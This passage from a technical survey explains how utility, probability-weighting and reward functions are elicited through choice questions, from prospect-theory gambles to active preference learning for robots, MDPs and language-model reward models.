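To choose type 2 questions, the analyst joins the increment vectors of $u$ and $w^+$ into one vector. In the simulations, this gave a polyhedron with 32 dimensions, 9 for utility and 23 for the weights. Its analytic center represents both a utility curve and a weighting function. The analyst picks a level $D$, then offers the amount whose utility is $D$ at the center against the probability whose weight is $D$ there, so the cut passes through the center.

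The longest axis has less influence here than in the earlier polyhedral methods. One of the two imaginary people at its ends always wants the largest probability within the budget $D$, and the other always wants the largest sure amount. Apart from ties, the axis can therefore affect the question only through the choice of $D$.

A small example in the paper has three unknowns. If we rescale its amounts so that the best gain is \$100, the first three questions all offer a 60 percent chance of \$100. Let $a$ be the utility of \$50 and $b$ the weight given to a 60 percent probability. Their true values are 0.679 and 0.560.

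| Sure amount | Choice | Inequality | Do the true values satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$50 | Sure amount | $a \ge b$ | Yes |
| \$27 | Gamble | $0.542\,a \le b$ | Yes |
| \$39 | Sure amount | $0.779\,a \ge b$ | No, because 0.529 is less than 0.560 |

The third answer is correct because the true utility of \$39 is 0.570. The straight-line approximation gives 0.529, a direction error that the full method prevents by adding breakpoints.

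Restoring linearity has a drawback that extra breakpoints cannot remove, because a type 2 answer shows only whether $u(x)$ or $w^+(p)$ is larger. If $u$ and $w^+$ fit all the answers, so do $\sqrt{u}$ and $\sqrt{w^+}$, and $\sqrt{u}$ is concave whenever $u$ is. No number of type 2 questions can distinguish between the two pairs, and the same is true of type 1 questions for losses.

### What the hit rates show

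Zhang, Delage and Xu simulated a person with an S-shaped value function and the same weighting function for gains and losses. After 50 questions each of types 1, 2 and 4, the analyst predicted the person's choices between 100 random lotteries and sure amounts. Over 20 repetitions, the hit rate reached 98 percent.

This is good evidence that the fitted functions together can predict choices, but weaker evidence that each function is right. The test also used over 150 questions, and the simulated person answered them all without mistakes. The error in the loss half of the fit leveled off after about 35 type 1 questions, and the error in the whole value function leveled off after about 20 questions of each main type.

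In another simulation, the analyst asked the same kind of person polyhedral questions but assumed expected utility. After 40 or more questions, the true value function lay outside the feasible set. Allowing for probability weighting therefore matters, even if the fitted functions are imperfect.

### Preference or mistake

Even after the analyst has estimated the weights, it is unclear whether a recommendation should use them. Hines and Larson leave the weights out of their regret formula, which combines the elicited utilities with the stated probabilities. Zhang, Delage and Xu describe expected utility as a normative benchmark but keep the weights in their final calculation of the cash needed to make a risky position acceptable. In one of their examples, this amount is 0.444 without weighting and 0.449 with it.

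Those who regard the weights as mistakes can point to plans that people don't carry out. Suppose someone has a 25 percent chance of reaching a second stage, where they can take \$3,000 or an 80 percent chance of \$4,000. Beforehand, this is a choice between a 25 percent chance of \$3,000 and a 20 percent chance of \$4,000, so a person with the usual preferences plans to gamble. If they reach the second stage, they want the sure \$3,000, and an adviser cannot follow both the plan and the later preference. Savage himself made similar choices on a problem that the economist Maurice Allais gave him, and later decided that he had made an error.

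The opposing view is that a person can fully understand the probabilities and still care about certainty. Ending up with nothing may feel worse after turning down a sure \$3,000 than after losing a long shot. An adviser who ignores this replaces the person's attitude to risk with the adviser's own. The disagreement partly depends on why people weight probabilities. If someone treats a 5 percent chance like 13 percent because they misjudge how often it will happen, correcting the weight helps them get what they want. If they know how often it will happen and still want to give it that weight, the case for correction is much weaker. An adviser can't tell from choices alone which explanation is right, but can show the person the conflict and ask whether they want to revise an answer.

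The two options in Hines and Larson's test show when the dispute matters. The table gives the value of each option for two possible middle prizes:

| Method of evaluation | 95% chance of \$2,700 | 95% chance of \$3,000 | 85% chance of \$3,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities inferred from standard gambles, stated probabilities | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| True utilities, weighted probabilities | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
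| True utilities, stated probabilities | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

If the middle prize is \$2,700, an adviser who relies on standard gambles recommends it, although the \$3,500 gamble is better whether or not probabilities are weighted. Both sides of the dispute should therefore want to remove the bias from the answers. If the prize is \$3,000, the sides disagree, because the person would choose the prize but the \$3,500 gamble has the higher expected utility.

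The choice of standard also affects how serious the errors in that test appear. Hines and Larson write that they evaluated the decisions with the weighting function, but on that scale a bad recommendation could lose only about 0.1. The excess losses above 0.15 therefore appear to have been calculated with the stated probabilities.

An adviser could calculate both recommendations and raise the issue with the person only when the two differ. This requires a reliable estimate of $u$ by itself, which a high hit rate does not guarantee. If the analyst mistook $\sqrt{u}$ for $u$, they would calculate an expected utility of 0.89 instead of 0.83 for the 95 percent chance of \$3,000, and the adviser would wrongly conclude that both standards favor that gamble.

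## Reward functions in planning and robotics

A robot makes a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the options it will have next. Someone has to specify what the robot should achieve, and people find this as hard to put into numbers as their preferences among laptops. Researchers have therefore adapted the elicitation methods developed for products and gambles to long sequences of actions.

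### Utility for a sequence of steps

The standard model is the *Markov decision process*. At each step the robot is in some state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and these two determine the probabilities of the next state. A *reward function* gives each pair a number $r(s,a)$. The utility of a whole sequence of states and actions, or *trajectory*, is the sum

$$G = r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$$

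The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer through corridor A or corridor B, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Entering A has a reward of 0 and delivering from there has a reward of 10, for a total of $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Entering B has a reward of 4 and delivering from there has a reward of 5, for a total of 8.5. If the analyst doesn't know the four rewards and the customer prefers route A, the answer implies

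$$r_{A1} + 0.9\,r_{A2} \ge r_{B1} + 0.9\,r_{B2}.$$

This is a half-space, like the one from a choice between two laptops. The rewards correspond to the partworths, and the discounted number of times a trajectory earns each reward corresponds to the attributes.

The expected utility of a *policy*, a rule that selects an action in every state, is also linear in the unknown rewards $r$, even when the next state is uncertain. It equals $r \cdot f$, where $f(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$.

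### Regret over a polytope of rewards

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, keep the polytope (bounded polyhedron) of all reward vectors $r$ that satisfy the linear inequalities $Cr \le d$. They recommend the policy with the smallest maximum regret over this set.

The number of policies makes minimax regret hard to compute. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 50 unknown rewards, but $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, ways to assign an action to each state. Regan and Boutilier use constraint generation, as in the car-rental problem. The program that finds the worst rival policy needs a binary variable for every state–action pair, so exact computation is practical only for small problems. Letting these variables take fractional values is much faster, and it changed the minimax regret by well under 10 percent on average.

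The analyst asks *bound queries* of the form "Is $r(s,a)$ at least $b$?", or uses a standard gamble instead. Each query halves the range of one reward. Regan and Boutilier compare two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. The first picks the reward with the widest range. The second, adapted from the current-solution rule, multiplies each range by how often the recommended policy or its worst rival visits that state and takes that action, and picks the largest product. For example, if neither policy ever enters a corridor, the reward for entering it cannot affect the regret between them.

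They tested both rules on 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions:

| Rule | Total length of the reward ranges left at the end | Effect on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Widest range | 15.6% | Slower reduction |
| Current solution | 67.8% | Zero after fewer than 100 queries on average |

The current-solution rule found a provably optimal policy while leaving two-thirds of the original uncertainty about rewards unresolved. It generated no queries about most state–action pairs and up to eight about a few important ones. The recommended policy was already near-optimal after fewer than 50 queries, so about half of the queries were needed only for the proof.

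When Regan and Boutilier judged the methods by worst-case utility, the rule did better than even the methods that maximize worst-case utility, except at the very start. It did better because it asked more relevant questions. In a second test, a data center had to divide three units of computing resources between two servers. This problem has 900 state–action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 queries, which covered only 12 percent of the pairs. Questions chosen with the worst-case utility rule covered 68 percent.

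All the answers were simulated and correct. A real person may have trouble with bound queries because these queries ask about the immediate reward of an action, separate from its consequences. Someone might rate entering corridor A highly because it leads to a good delivery, although the reward for entering it is 0. Regan and Boutilier acknowledge this problem and suggest queries that compare trajectories or policies instead.

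### Removing volume with pairs of trajectories

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used such comparisons to learn reward functions for cars and robots. People may be unable to demonstrate an aggressive driving maneuver or score one numerically, but they can watch two versions and pick the one they prefer.

The utility of a trajectory $\xi$ is $w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi$ adds up a few features along the trajectory and $w$ is the unknown weight vector. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes five features for driving: the edges of the road, the lane, speed, heading and distance from another car. Both trajectories in a question start from the same situation, and the other car behaves the same way in both. Choosing $\xi_A$ over $\xi_B$ gives the cut $w \cdot (\Phi(\xi_A) - \Phi(\xi_B)) = 0$.

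Unlike the attributes of invented products, these features cannot be set freely, because a car has to obey the laws of motion. The method therefore searches over the cars' starting positions and controls instead of choosing a cut first. It also uses a logit model to allow for mistaken answers, so candidates on the wrong side of the cut lose weight but are not eliminated.

To choose a question, the analyst maximizes

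$$\min\big\{\, \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(A \mid w)],\; \mathbb{E}_w[1 - P(B \mid w)] \,\big\},$$

where $P(A \mid w)$ is the probability that a person with weights $w$ picks trajectory A. After an answer, the analyst multiplies the weight of each candidate by the probability of that answer, without rescaling. The formula gives the total weight that this step removes in the worse case, which Sadigh and colleagues treat as the removed volume. If the analyst could always find the best question, asking $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as many questions as the best adaptive plan would remove at least $1-\epsilon$ times as much volume.

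In driving simulations, the method's estimates were significantly closer to the true weights than estimates from either questions not chosen for volume removal or questions picked from a fixed sample of trajectories. The advantage over the fixed sample disappeared when Sadigh let the features take values that no real trajectory could produce.

In a small study with real people, participants answered 10 questions each and then rated driving based on the learned weights higher than driving based on altered weights. However, most ended up with very similar weights, so the study doesn't show that the method can adapt to individual tastes.

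The search was also slow. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, measured 79 to 189 seconds per question on five simulated tasks. Preparing ten questions at a time from a large sample of trajectories reduced this to between 4 and 6 seconds, but on a simple test system the batch method needed more questions to learn the weights equally well.

### Why identical trajectories get the top score

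In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found that volume removal has a more basic flaw. The method gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories, although the person's choice between them can reveal nothing.

To see why, suppose a question offers $K$ trajectories, and let $\bar p_q$ be the average probability, over the current candidates, that the person picks trajectory $q$. If the person does pick it, the remaining weight is $\bar p_q$ and the removed weight is $1 - \bar p_q$. The expected removal is therefore

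$$\sum_q \bar p_q\,(1 - \bar p_q) \;=\; 1 - \sum_q \bar p_q^{\,2} \;\le\; 1 - \frac1K.$$

The maximum occurs when every $\bar p_q$ equals $1/K$. A question whose trajectories are all identical reaches this maximum, because every candidate gives each trajectory a probability of $1/K$. With two identical trajectories, the update multiplies every candidate's weight by 1/2, so the distribution is unchanged once the analyst rescales the weights to sum to 1, even though the question appears to remove half of the volume.

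If answers are error-free and there are no ties, each answer removes weight only from the candidates it contradicts, so the score measures real progress. With noisy answers, the score no longer reliably measures progress, because a candidate can lose weight without becoming less likely relative to the others.

According to Bıyık and colleagues, volume removal works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck before it finds the best-scoring question. The options in the questions it does find can still be too similar to choose between. If a robot's ideal speed could be anything from 0 to 10 meters per second, volume removal might produce a question comparing 4.9 and 5.1, which most people could not tell apart.

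Bıyık and colleagues propose maximizing the expected information instead:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The first term is high when the analyst can't predict the answer. The second is high when the answer would be hard to predict even if the analyst knew the weights, because the person finds the options about equally good. A good question is therefore one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the analyst can't predict. For two identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit and the information is zero.

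The laptop questions that followed query 1 show how differently the two criteria rank the same questions. As before, the logit model has $k = 10$:

| Question | Expected volume removed | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical laptops | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Battery laptop or middling laptop | 0.50 | 0.36 bits |
| Battery laptop or fast, light laptop | 0.50 | 0.60 bits |
| Battery laptop or one that scores 0.8 on everything | 0.24 | 0.19 bits |

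Volume removal gives the first three questions the same score. It also ranks the useless question above the last one, which is lopsided but still gives the analyst some information.

In simulations of four tasks, the weights were learned faster when queries were chosen by information gain than by volume removal. This was still true when people could answer "about equal", an option that prevents a query comparing identical trajectories from getting the top score.

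Bıyık and colleagues then tested both criteria on people. Fifteen participants judged a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 judged a real robot arm. In each experiment, participants answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks ($p < 0.005$). On the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer information-gain pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the behavior produced by their information-gain answers ($p < 0.05$). The groups were small, but this is direct evidence that easier questions can lead to better results.

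The same criterion suggests when to stop if each question has a cost in the same units as information: the analyst stops when no question is worth its cost. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is optimal, but their proof only shows that continuing with a list of questions fixed in advance would do no better. A question that isn't worth its cost alone could still be worth asking if its answer shows which question to ask next.

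### Reward functions that no question can separate

Even with unlimited, perfectly chosen questions, the set of reward functions may not shrink to a single function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions remain for different kinds of data. They let the reward depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on the current state $s$ and action $a$.

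One source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state and is zero wherever a trajectory ends (it has nothing to do with the driving features), and define

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Whatever this adds on entering a state, it subtracts again on leaving. Over a whole trajectory, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, which is the same for every trajectory that starts in $s_0$. In the delivery example, let $\Phi$ be 10 in corridor A and zero elsewhere:

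| Reward function | Entering A | Delivering from A | Total for route A | Total for route B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Shaped | 9 | 0 | 9 | 8.5 |

The reasons for taking route A differ under the two functions, but each complete route has the same utility under both. Comparisons between complete routes therefore cannot distinguish the two functions, and neither can gambles. Geometrically, every available cut is parallel to the line joining the two functions, so the feasible set never gets shorter in that direction.

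Questions about parts of a route can separate the original reward function from the shaped one. The original function gives 4 for entering B and 0 for entering A, while the shaped function gives 4 for B and 9 for A. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of all possible route fragments determine the reward of every possible step, if the answers follow a logit model with known accuracy. But people are most likely to misread these same questions, because a person who judges entering A by where it leads will answer as if the shaped function were the true one.

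The theorem also oddly implies that noisy answers can reveal more than perfect ones. A perfect answer shows only which trajectory is better, but under the logit model the frequency of mistakes also shows by how much, because people make fewer mistakes when the difference is large. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Choices between lotteries over trajectories are a safer source of the same information because, like standard gambles, they measure relative differences in utility without relying on mistakes.

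The remaining ambiguity is often harmless, because the original and shaped reward functions recommend the same policy. An analyst who needs only a policy can therefore aim to identify a set of equivalent reward functions rather than a single one. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment that the data came from. Error-free comparisons of trajectories are an exception, because the order of the outcomes doesn't determine whether a risky action is better than a safe one.

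Reward functions that are equivalent in one environment may not be in another. Suppose a robot's action leads to outcome 1 or outcome 2 with equal probability. One reward function gives them 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 10. Both average 5, so an expert who maximizes expected reward would behave the same way under either. If the robot's wheels wear down and outcome 1 becomes 90 percent likely, the averages become 9 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the data depend only on such averages, the learned reward can be arbitrarily wrong for every action whose probabilities have changed.

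This matters most for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers rewards from an expert's behavior instead of from answers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows exactly which reward functions produce the same behavior under three common models of the expert. In two of these models, the expert chooses better actions more often but not always. Under either of these two, reward functions produce the same behavior if and only if they differ by potential shaping and by shifts of reward between outcomes that keep the average reward the same.

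### Active reward queries in 2025 and 2026

Differences between reward functions may not show in a given environment, so the analyst can choose the environment as well as the trajectories. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) does this with an information-gain criterion. In tests with 10 simulated users, the method reached the true reward within 15 rounds on both a grid world and street maps. Its reward error was 84 percent lower than the best rival method's on the grid and 97 percent lower on the maps, but its policy accuracy was only 5 and 1 percentage points higher. On the maps, accuracy was already about 90 percent before the first question, so most of the improvement in the reward did not change what the robot would do.

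Other recent work changes the assumptions about how people answer. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, assume that answers are unreliable both when options are nearly identical, as in the logit model, and when they are entirely dissimilar. They then construct the most informative question under this model, which makes extreme contrasts less likely than under a logit model, which favors them.

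*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also uses information gain but allows for features that the person ignores. Someone who watches two robot movements may notice the speed and overlook how close the arm came to a glass. An ordinary update would treat the choice as evidence of how much the person cares about both. The paper gives each feature its own attention level in each question. If the level for distance from the glass is zero, the update leaves that feature out, and the choice does not change the estimate of how much the person cares about it.

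A neural network reward model can have far too many parameters to represent the candidates with a polyhedron or a sample. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) first trains the network on a few answers and finds the main directions in which its parameters moved during training. It then tracks a normal distribution over only those directions and updates it after each answer with a Kalman filter, a standard method for revising a mean and covariance. This resembles the ellipsoidal method for products, but it cannot represent a reward function that requires changing the parameters in another direction.

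Developers of language models also learn rewards from comparisons, here between two responses to the same prompt, and then train the model to produce responses with high reward. To reduce the cost of collecting these comparisons, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a criterion for choosing which pairs to compare. Earlier methods mostly had worst-case guarantees. The new criterion's guarantee depends on the difficulty of the particular problem, so the bound on the number of comparisons can be lower when the better responses are easy to identify.
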